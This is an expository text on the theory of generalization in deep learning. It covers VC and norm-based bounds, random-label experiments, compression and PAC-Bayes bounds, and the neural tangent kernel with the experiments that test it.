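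### One network and all networks

If a network is fixed before any examples are collected, its mistakes on n random examples behave like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 50,000 examples, the two are within 0.6 percentage points at least 95 percent of the time, which is why test sets work.

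The same calculation fails for training error, because training chooses the network after seeing the examples and favours networks that do well on them. Uniform convergence gets around this by requiring training error and true error to be close for every function in the class at once, so the guarantee covers whichever one training chooses. If the class contains M functions, the probability that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the permitted probability of failure, gives

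gap ≤ √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

Apart from constants, the bound is √(complexity/n), where complexity is the logarithm of the number of functions and n is the number of training examples. A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each has 2^320,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 examples and the constants included, the bound is about 47, or 4,700 percent.

Many of those settings classify the examples identically, so counting them all is wasteful. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis counted labelings instead. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest k for which some set of k inputs exists that the class can label in all 2^k ways. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. Once n exceeds the VC dimension v, the class can label n inputs in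 at most (en/v)^v ways, and the logarithm of such a count replaces ln M. (Classifiers with more than two classes need a related dimension.)

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters is an unreliable substitute for the VC dimension, since the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) report in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights.

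Ignoring logarithms and constants, a VC dimension of 10 million and 50,000 images give

√(10,000,000 / 50,000) = √200 ≈ 14

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 14 on the gap is vacuous. Lowering the bound to 1 would take 10 million images, and lowering it to 0.1 would take a billion. Much smaller networks have the same problem. Dziugaite and Roy point out that 72 hidden neurons are already too many for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the first layer alone then has 56,448 weights (72 × 784) and their version of the dataset has 55,000 training images.

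The bound is still valid at n = 50,000, as it is at every other n, and no experiment has contradicted it. But it did not become informative for the networks and data sets people use, as had been expected. It has to hold for the worst possible distribution of examples, and photographs are evidently far from the worst. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a forum retrospective, claims that if the VC results were tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on new data. That doesn't follow, because tightness in the worst case means only that the network does poorly on some distribution.

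### Random labels

Training might still reach only a small, simple part of the class, in which case the relevant complexity would be much lower than the number of weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training standard image networks on random labels. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and about 1.28 million from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. They kept the learning rates and other settings they had used for the true labels.

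| Network (data) | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CIFAR-10) | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (CIFAR-10) | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 (CIFAR-10) | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 (CIFAR-10) | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 59.8% | 95.2% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on test data, with an accuracy of about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet. In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, applied one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, shuffled each image differently, and replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted the training data in every case. Test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

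Zhang and colleagues report that fitting random labels increased training time by only a "small constant factor", which the retrospective puts at 1.5 to 3.5. The factor varies with the task. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments on MNIST, a network with 600 hidden neurons needed 120 passes through the data to fit random labels, while they used 20 passes for the true labels.

A small construction shows why the networks could memorize so much. It projects the n training inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each of n ReLU neurons a threshold just below a different projected point. The first neuron responds to every example, the second to all but the first example, and so on. The construction then sets the output weights one at a time, each fitting the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. This takes 2n + d weights for inputs of dimension d, or 103,072 for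 CIFAR-10, and the networks in the experiments had more than a million. The experiments showed that ordinary training finds such weights, which the construction does not prove.

The experiment rules out explanations based on label-independent bounds. On random CIFAR-10 labels, the generalization gap is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. A bound that doesn't depend on the labels has the same value for the true labels, so it is useless there too. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension of the network, or of whatever part of the class training can reach. It also applies to those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random labels, and uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one example can change the result.

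Explicit regularization, such as penalizing large weights, explained generalization little better. Turning all of it off on ImageNet reduced test accuracy from 77.8 to 59.8 percent, a substantial loss but still about 600 times better than guessing. With a weight penalty and dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training), the network still fitted 91 percent of the random labels. However, the small AlexNet with a weight penalty failed to converge on random labels.

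Sterkenburg and colleagues add a theoretical argument. If noise makes an error rate of at least 10 percent unavoidable, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between training and test error, however much data it is trained on. A valid bound on that gap therefore cannot shrink to zero as 1/√n. They conclude that such bounds must be vacuous. That is too strong, because a bound of 15 percent would still be informative.

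### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Zhang and colleagues left open a bound that depends on the trained network itself. Networks that memorize random labels might have larger weights, for instance, and then the bound could be small for true labels and large for random ones. In 2017 two groups, one led by Peter Bartlett and the other by Behnam Neyshabur, derived bounds of this kind. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the version by Neyshabur and colleagues is

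gap ≤ B · L · √h · s · r / (γ√n)

for inputs of length at most B and a network with L layers of width h. The factor s is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which are the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch an input. The factor r measures how far the weights moved during training. The margin γ is the amount by which the score of the right class must exceed every other score, and the bound counts a training example with a smaller margin as an error.

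The numerator of these bounds turned out to grow with n, the number of training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on different amounts of MNIST data, stopping when 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The distance the weights moved grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by a factor of 2.7 but increased the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8, whereas the older bounds based on counting parameters decrease with more data.

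These exponents come from training on one example per step, which is rare in practice. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Still, batch size should not make a quantity that explains generalization move in the wrong direction. Small norms don't reliably indicate good generalization in simpler models either. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST images for a kernel method, the norm of the solution rose from 220 to 390 and the test error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent.

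### Flipping the noise

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better measure of the weights could make uniform convergence give a useful bound. They constructed a case with only a linear classifier in which no measure does. The steps below use their construction with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates.

1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent of the label, follow a bell curve around zero, and have a total squared length of about 32.
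2. The weights start at zero and take one gradient step, which adds y times the input for every training example. The signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of all the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label.
3. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 toward the right answer. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes a random amount of typical size 1, so the classifier errs on about 0.004 percent of new examples.
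4. On a training example, the noise also matches its own stored copy, which adds 32. The total is about 36, and the classifier gets every training example right.
5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label. The total becomes 4 − 32, or −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

Because the bell curve is symmetric, the flipped data set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform-convergence guarantee may exclude some unlucky data sets, with total probability δ. The theorem assumes δ is at most 1/4, so the guarantee can't exclude a member of every flipped pair, which would mean excluding at least half of all data sets by probability. In at least one pair, then, both data sets are covered, and the bound must hold when the classifier trained on the original set is evaluated on the flipped set. That classifier's measured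 error on the flipped set is 100 percent and its true error is almost zero, so the bound must be nearly 1.

This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of them nearly perfect on new data. No measure of complexity can narrow the class further without excluding some of the classifiers that training produces.

A similar effect appeared in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, and the network misclassified them all. Near each training point, the boundary between the classes bulged far enough to include the matching point on the other sphere. They conjecture that deep networks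 in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small irregularities around the training data.

The flipped data set has a high measured error and a low true error, which is the opposite of overfitting. A one-sided guarantee, which only limits how far the true error can exceed the training error, could hold despite it. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover such guarantees, but say that the existing techniques are hard to make purely one-sided. The theorem also doesn't cover training with explicit regularization, and because it uses a constructed distribution, it doesn't prove that uniform convergence fails for photographs.

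The retrospective's author concedes that "killed" exaggerates what Zhang and colleagues did, and uses "deep learning theory" to mean only the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to trained networks. In the comments, one reader objects that newer theories, such as those of infinitely wide networks, offer other explanations of generalization. The reader compares the field to early twentieth-century physics, which was on the right track even though it explained only fragments of how the sun works. The author replies that physicists of that period already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, whereas deep learning theory has scaling laws but hardly any explanation of the mechanism. The author supports more research on theory, but wants a new approach to offer either a clear insight that the older theory lacked or interesting experimental results.

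### Generalization bounds from file sizes

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had a suitable bound all along. The derivation of uniform convergence divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all M functions. One can divide it unequally instead, giving function h the share δ·P(h), where the shares P(h) add up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

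true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The bound is tight for functions to which P assigns a large share of the probability, and it no longer depends on the size of the class. P is called a prior, but it doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and the bound is valid for any P that doesn't depend on the training examples.

A convenient choice comes from file sizes. Fix a file format in advance and give a function with a description of b bits the share 2^(−b), apart from a small correction. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b. For 50,000 examples and any network:

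| Description of the network | Bits | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million weights of 32 bits | 320 million | 4,700% |
| 10 million weights of 1 bit | 10 million | 830% |
| File of 18 kilobytes | 144,000 | 100% |
| File of 4.5 kilobytes | 36,000 | 50% |
| File of 180 bytes | 1,440 | 10% |

The bound is informative only if the description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example. It also passes the random-label test, because it is vacuous, as it should be, for a network that has memorized random labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and anyone with the images and the network's file can recover them all. The file therefore can't fit into 144,000 bits, except by an extraordinary coincidence.

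The format must be fixed before training. Otherwise, someone could train a network and then invent a format that describes it in a single bit.

PAC-Bayes bounds refine this idea. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn again from a distribution Q for each prediction. The term ln(1/P(h)) is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Q and the prior, which measures, in nats, the information needed to get from the prior to Q. If a wide region of weights works almost equally well, Q can be broad and takes little information to specify.

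Dziugaite and Roy used this to obtain what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They grouped the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Starting from a trained network, they searched for a distribution Q with a low training error and a small divergence from a prior centred on the random initial weights. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats (about 930 bytes), or 0.094 nats for each of the 55,000 training examples. With a training error of 2.8 percent, the simple formula would give a bound of about 25 percent, and a sharper one gave 16.1 percent.

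| | 471,000 weights | 2.4 million weights | Random labels, 472,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | 22.3% | 135% |
| Test error with random weights from Q | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| Test error of the original network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |

By comparison, their best upper bound on the smaller network's VC dimension is 26 million, and √(26,000,000/55,000) is about 22, or 2,200 percent.

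In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, extended compression bounds to harder image datasets. They trained a modest number of adjustable values, which a fixed random rule expands into all the network's weights, and rounded those values coarsely. The compressed file contains the rounded values and the seed for the random rule. Their bound on the error rate was about 58 percent for CIFAR-10 and 94 percent for ImageNet, compared with error rates of 90 and 99.9 percent for random guessing. When they used part of the training data to choose the prior, the CIFAR-10 bound fell to about 17 percent. This is legitimate if the bound is computed on the rest of the data, but it is close to using a test set, which would give a tighter bound.

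### Language models

Language models train on so much text that meaningful bounds are easier to obtain, but their loss has no upper limit because a model can assign almost no probability to the next token. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. For a heavily compressed model the size of the smallest GPT-2, they obtained a bound of about 12 bits per token. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and a normally trained model of that size has a loss between 4 and 5. The bound treated whole documents as the independent examples, which wastes most of the data.

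A second paper from the group that year counted tokens instead, using martingales, a tool for sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones. Counting tokens allowed much milder compression, such as storing a trained model with fewer bits per weight, and gave informative bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model has 20 training tokens per weight, as Chinchilla did, and works well at 4 bits per weight. Its description then takes 0.2 bits, or 0.14 nats, per token. Mixing in 10 percent uniform guessing over 32,000 tokens keeps the loss below 12.7 nats, and the gap is at most

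12.7 × √(0.14/2) ≈ 3.3 nats

With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 5.4 nats, compared with 10.4 for guessing. For Llama 3 8B, which has 1,900 tokens per weight and a larger vocabulary, the same formula gives a gap of at most about 0.4 nats.

The formula gives the same gap for every model with 20 tokens per weight, so it can't show whether larger models generalize better. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a bound that uses the measured variance of the loss instead of its full range. The bound also depends on the number of weights per token and the error from rounding the weights. As models and data grow together in the recommended proportion, the number of weights per token stays constant while the variance and rounding error shrink, so the bound on the gap falls.

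These token-level bounds limit the average loss on a newly sampled next token after the contexts that occurred in the training text, and they don't directly cover new documents. None of the bounds, for images or text, covers a change in the source of the data, such as a shift to kinds of questions that the training text didn't contain.

### Compressed networks and deployed ones

Most of these guarantees apply to a modified network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1 percent is for the network with random weights, which has a test error of 3.4 percent, rather than for the original, which has a test error of 1.8 percent. Lotfi's early bounds apply to networks trained in a compressible form. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that such modifications work because they remove the small irregularities that make uniform convergence fail. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves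 a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. They prove, however, that no uniform-convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier.

The objection doesn't apply if people deploy the compressed network, as they often do with language models at 4 or 8 bits per weight. Otherwise, one could run both networks on new, unlabelled inputs and count how often they disagree. The original network's error rate is at most the compressed network's error rate plus their disagreement rate.

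Ranking networks by their error is a harder test for a bound. Choosing the network with the best bound would have worked badly for Dziugaite and Roy's six networks trained on true labels. The one with the best bound (16.1 percent) tied for the highest test error, 1.8 percent, while the most accurate, at 1.3 percent, had the second-worst bound, 20.1 percent. However, the bounds apply to the networks with random weights, which all had nearly the same error. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues published a much larger comparison of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Many measures based on norms ranked the networks in the wrong order, while some based on the flatness of the loss around the trained weights did better.

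Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. When a model class is large compared with the data, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight.

A simplified version of the argument compares two situations in which a labeling rule is drawn at random from a class that contains every possible labeling. In the first, the algorithm happens to be built to always output that rule, so its error is zero. In the second, the algorithm outputs a random function that fits the training examples, and its error on new inputs is about 50 percent. Someone who sees only the training set and the resulting function can't tell the situations apart, because each pairing of training set and function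 has the same probability in both. A bound computed only from that pair therefore can't be near zero in the first situation and at least 50 percent in the second.

They also considered bounds that depend on the learning algorithm. If an algorithm does well on certain sets of distributions, no such bound can be uniformly tight for it either. These results don't rule out a bound that is tight on photographs and loose elsewhere, but whoever proposes one must say what is special about photographs, and the bound's tightness depends on that assumption.

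### Why short descriptions exist

Wilson argues more broadly that the supposedly strange behaviour of deep networks also occurs in simple models. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, reproduces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found when they randomized some labels. Wilson attributes this behaviour to the combination of a flexible model and a preference for simple solutions. He doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists representation learning among the features that do set deep networks apart.

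Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that calling a preference "simplicity" doesn't explain why it helps. Proofs in classical theory connect the simplicity of a class of functions to generalization. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe that function. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds may be an exception, but point out that these are tight only when functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute such short descriptions to the large amount of structure in real data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues regard as the kind of assumption that needs justification.

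Their criticism doesn't affect the guarantee. If a short file in a format fixed beforehand fits the training examples, the bound holds for any source of data and any format, however arbitrary. But a test set of 10,000 images gives a much tighter guarantee, to within about half a percentage point in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments. The main reason to want a bound from training data is to learn why networks generalize, and file sizes can't show why gradient descent, starting from millions of random weights, finds a function that fits photographs and also compresses well.

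## The neural tangent kernel and networks that do not learn features

A generalization bound takes the trained network as given. Explaining why gradient descent arrives at that network requires following the weights through training. Nobody can do this with equations for a network of ordinary width, but it is possible for an infinitely wide one, at least under one way of taking the limit. The resulting theory makes precise predictions, many of which researchers have tested.

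### Random networks of infinite width

In the 1990s Radford Neal studied what a network with one hidden layer computes before any training. Write its output as

f(x) = [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)] / √N

and draw all the weights independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For a given input, the output is a sum of N independent random terms, and dividing by √N keeps its typical size the same at every width. By the central limit theorem, the output follows a bell curve in the limit. The outputs for several inputs together follow a multidimensional bell curve, and mathematicians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process. It depends only on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

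K(x, x′) = average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over random w

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, credit Neal with first noticing this connection, which others later extended to deep and convolutional networks. They also explain that the infinite network performs kernel regression with K if gradient descent trains only the output weights and leaves the hidden ones at their random values, whereas people normally train all the layers.

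### Small changes that add up

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) worked out what happens when gradient descent trains every layer of an infinitely wide network. The argument is easiest to follow with one hidden layer.

1. The output depends only weakly on each weight. Its derivative with respect to aᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√N, and its derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)x/√N.
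2. A gradient step on a training example x′ with label y changes each weight by −η(f(x′) − y) times the derivative at x′. Every weight therefore moves by about 1/√N.
3. To find the effect on another input x, multiply each weight's change by the derivative at x and add up the results. The output f(x) changes by −η(f(x′) − y)Θ(x, x′), where Θ(x, x′) is the average over all neurons of φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ²φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′)(x·x′).
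4. Before training, Θ is an average of N random terms, so it approaches a fixed value as N grows. Because training moves each weight by only about 1/√N, it also changes Θ by only about 1/√N. In the limit, Θ stays constant.

With 10,000 neurons, each weight has a typical size of 1 and moves by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.0001. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the 10,000 small effects add up to about 1 instead of cancelling.

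The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1, it equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 for inputs at an angle of 60 degrees and 0.16 for inputs at right angles. A training step on one input that raises its output by 0.1 therefore raises the output for an input at 60 degrees to it by 0.047, and training never changes that ratio.

Since the weights barely move, a linear approximation describes the network throughout training:

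f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This is linear regression. The gradient at the initial weights θ₀ acts as a fixed list of features of x, and training only changes the coefficient on each feature. Theorists call this lazy training.

The hidden layer of a "lazy" network still contributes. For two identical inputs of length 1, the output weights and the hidden weights each supply half of Θ. Jacot and colleagues point out that individual hidden neurons hardly change but that their collective change matters. The network doesn't learn features, because no neuron comes to respond to anything new.

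Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant when the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Arora and colleagues then proved that a sufficiently wide finite network, after full training, makes predictions close to those of kernel regression, but their proof requires networks far wider than those in use. Both results depend on the factor 1/√N, and under some other scalings the hidden neurons do learn features at infinite width.

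### What the kernel explains

A network's loss can have many separate valleys as a function of the weights, so it was unclear why gradient descent so reliably reaches zero training loss. But the squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the outputs, and in the NTK limit the outputs on the training examples obey a linear equation. The error therefore splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is an eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between training examples. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that they are positive for distinct inputs of equal length, as long as the network has at least one hidden layer and φ is not a polynomial.

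This holds for any labels, including random ones. The theory therefore explains Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can memorize random labels, at least for networks wide enough to train in the lazy regime.

The eigenvalues also determine what the network learns first. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the two largest eigenvalues were 0.0457 and 0.00108, so the error in the second component takes 42 times as long to halve as the error in the first, which was nearly constant across the digits. With typical kernels, smooth functions have larger eigenvalues than functions that oscillate quickly. A lazy network therefore fits the smooth part of the data first, and stopping early leaves out much of the noise. Full training still favors smooth functions, because kernel regression gives the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the data, and rapid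 oscillation makes the norm large.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls neural tangent kernel theory one of the most successful tools for analyzing how networks train and generalize, and credits it with reviving research on kernel regression. Because the theory describes gradient descent from a random start, it answers questions that universal approximation and consistency theorems leave open. It describes the networks people train only if their kernels stay nearly constant during training.

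### Kernels against networks on photographs

Infinite networks can be tested because kernel regression gives their exact predictions. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the kernel for convolutional networks and compared it with networks of 1,024 channels on CIFAR-10. They turned off data augmentation, batch normalization and other common aids to make the two comparable. Some networks used pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the output layer.

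| Layers | Network without pooling | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel was 10 percentage points more accurate than any earlier pure kernel method, and 6 points less accurate than the best network. Kernels did better than networks in the shallow cases, though the three-layer network without pooling did not fit all its training data. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers added almost 16 points to the network's accuracy and nothing to the kernel's, so finite networks evidently gained something from the extra layers that infinite ones could not.

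Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* and got more mixed results. They started with networks trained with a small learning rate and no regularization, then changed one condition at a time. They used fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, mostly on CIFAR-10.

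Lee and colleagues found that fully connected networks did worse than their kernels, even with a large learning rate, a weight penalty or early stopping. The networks caught up only when the predictions of several, started from different random weights, were averaged. Each network keeps some of its initial random function throughout training, and averaging removes it, as kernel regression does. In this case the finite networks did worse mainly because of that randomness. So finite networks are not always better than infinite ones.

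For convolutional networks with pooling, the finite networks outperformed the kernels, and averaging increased their lead. Part of the gap came from preprocessing. A regularized form of whitening, which reduces the correlations between pixels, brought the kernel to within 1 or 2 points of the basic network. With augmented data as well, the best kernel reached 84.8 percent accuracy. Another group reported 89.8 percent, but its kernel doesn't correspond to any finite network, and the group tuned it on the test set. Good networks trained with all the usual methods exceed 95 percent. Kernels also require a lot of computation. A single one with pooling took about 1,200 hours of GPU time to calculate for CIFAR-10.

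Lee and colleagues also compared the NTK with Neal's kind of kernel, in which only the output layer learns. When they tuned both carefully, Neal's kind was usually more accurate. Training the hidden layers lazily therefore brought no advantage, which is evidence against the idea that the NTK captures what hidden layers contribute in practice.

The infinite-width limit can lose the benefit of a convolutional network's shared weights. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so if an object moves, the pattern of active neurons moves with it. Without pooling, this sharing provably has no effect on the outputs of an infinitely wide network. When Lee and colleagues shifted or cropped test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrow version of the convolutional network, trained with a weight penalty, lost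 accuracy much more slowly. Making the network wider only takes it further from the narrow network's behaviour.

### Learning curves

A difference of 6 percentage points can look small or large depending on the data set and the settings. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large collection of artificially generated pictures resembling CIFAR-10. The network used the NTK scaling, and they trained it and its kernels with the same optimizer and settings.

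The network's test error fell as n^(−0.307), where n is the number of training examples, and the infinite kernel's fell as n^(−0.213). Halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and about 26 times as much for the kernel. Vyas and colleagues also computed a kernel from the finite network's initial gradients, and its error fell even more slowly, as n^(−0.185).

| Change to the network or its training | Exponent, network | Exponent, infinite kernel |
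|---|---|---|
| None (64 channels) | 0.307 | 0.213 |
| 16 channels | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Whole data set at each step | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 0.213 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 | 0.219 |

Under this scaling, the network must eventually behave like the kernel as it gets wider, so extra width must at some point reduce accuracy. Vyas and colleagues could observe this with small training sets. With 4,000 examples, accuracy first improved with width and then declined toward that of the infinite kernel. The decline was stronger in a second task, classifying digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even, with only 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels.

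They chose these tasks partly because kernels are practical to compute on them, and they don't claim the same result for every data set. Still, the experiment rules out the simplest defence of the NTK, that the kernel captures most of what a network does and misses only a few percentage points. When the exponents differ, the ratio between the two errors keeps growing with more data, as long as both power laws hold.

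### Algorithms built on the theory

If practical networks were nearly lazy, some tools for linear models should work on them. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi tested this in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) for optimization, uncertainty estimation and learning several tasks in sequence.

Natural gradient descent is a training method that uses information about curvature to choose better steps. A theorem guarantees that it converges quickly if, among other conditions, the network's gradients hardly change within a certain distance of the initial weights. Wenger and colleagues checked this condition on networks of increasing width. The theory guarantees that the condition holds at some width, but it failed for networks with one hidden layer and up to 10 million neurons, even with only 16 training examples. For a practical image network trained on 400 pictures,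 the measured change was many orders of magnitude too large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so natural gradient descent may still work well on such networks, though the NTK argument can't be the reason.

The test of uncertainty used bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward for that action only. It must balance actions that look good against those it knows little about, so it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted reward. One method sets the size of the bonus by NTK theory and has near-optimal guarantees. In practice, the bonus grew so large that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore. It beat only random choice on the benchmarks, and increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant bonus worked best, and the method's inventors had used a constant bonus in their own experiments.

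The third prediction was that wide networks would forget less when they train on new tasks, because lazy weights hardly move. In a network with one hidden layer that classified rotated digits, forgetting did decrease with width, and the relative change in the weights went toward zero. Deeper image networks also forgot less when wider, but only if Wenger and colleagues stopped training after a few passes through the data, before the networks had learned much to forget. When they trained the networks to high accuracy on each task, forgetting did not decrease with width, and the weights continued to move substantially.

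### Why pretraining can't change a fixed kernel

The limiting kernel depends only on the network's depth, the function φ and the variance of the initial weights, not on the training data. This is a serious problem for any account of modern practice, because developers first train a network on a large general data set (pretraining) and then adapt it to a task with far fewer examples.

Suppose someone trains an infinitely wide network on a million photographs of animals, replaces the output layer with a new random one, and continues training on 100 X-ray images. Pretraining has moved each hidden weight by an infinitely small amount, so the kernel for the X-rays is the same as for a random network, and the photographs have made no difference.

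If the network keeps its old output layer, it starts from the function f₀ that it learned in pretraining. After further training on the new examples, it computes

f₀(x) + a correction

where the correction is kernel regression on the errors that f₀ makes on those examples. This helps if the old answers are nearly right for the new task. But a new example still affects other inputs exactly as it would have without pretraining, because the similarity between them is the same.

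A network with several outputs has the same limitation. Jacot and colleagues note that in the infinite-width limit it behaves like several single-output networks trained independently. A finite network that learns to recognize cats may develop neurons that detect fur and also help it recognize dogs, but a network in this limit cannot.

In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2019) makes the same criticism of infinite Bayesian networks, which average over all possible weights instead of using gradient descent. Settings chosen before training fix their kernel, so these networks can't learn representations. Aitchison also notes that they perform much worse than the best finite networks.

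The kernels of real networks change during training, and Vyas and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained a network on between 1,000 and about a million of the generated pictures, computed a kernel from the trained network's gradients, and used it to fit 500 examples. The kernel improved as the network trained on more pictures, whereas in the NTK limit it would not have improved at all. It also kept improving through most of training, not only at the start. But when the kernel came from a network trained on a fixed number of pictures, the kernel's error fell more slowly with additional data than the error of a network that kept learning features.

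### Sernau's objection

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disagrees with most researchers, who attribute the weakness of infinite networks to their lack of feature learning. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains neurons arbitrarily close to every possible neuron, and the output layer can give the useful ones larger weights than the rest. Sernau proves that, under mild conditions, changing only the output weights can have the same effect as any change that training could make to the hidden neurons.

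In Sernau's view, much of the gap comes from the optimizer. The usual infinite limits model plain gradient descent, but language models train with Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Sernau built a kernel that follows a modified version of Adam and tested it in a six-layer transformer trained on web text, changing only the fully connected blocks. The standard kernel did worse than an ordinary block whose hidden weights were frozen. Since neither learns features, feature learning can't explain that difference. The new kernel closely matched the frozen block at many widths.

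This is good evidence that the optimizer matters, but it doesn't show that feature learning is unimportant. Showing that would require the kernel to match the block with trainable hidden weights, and Sernau leaves that comparison to future work.

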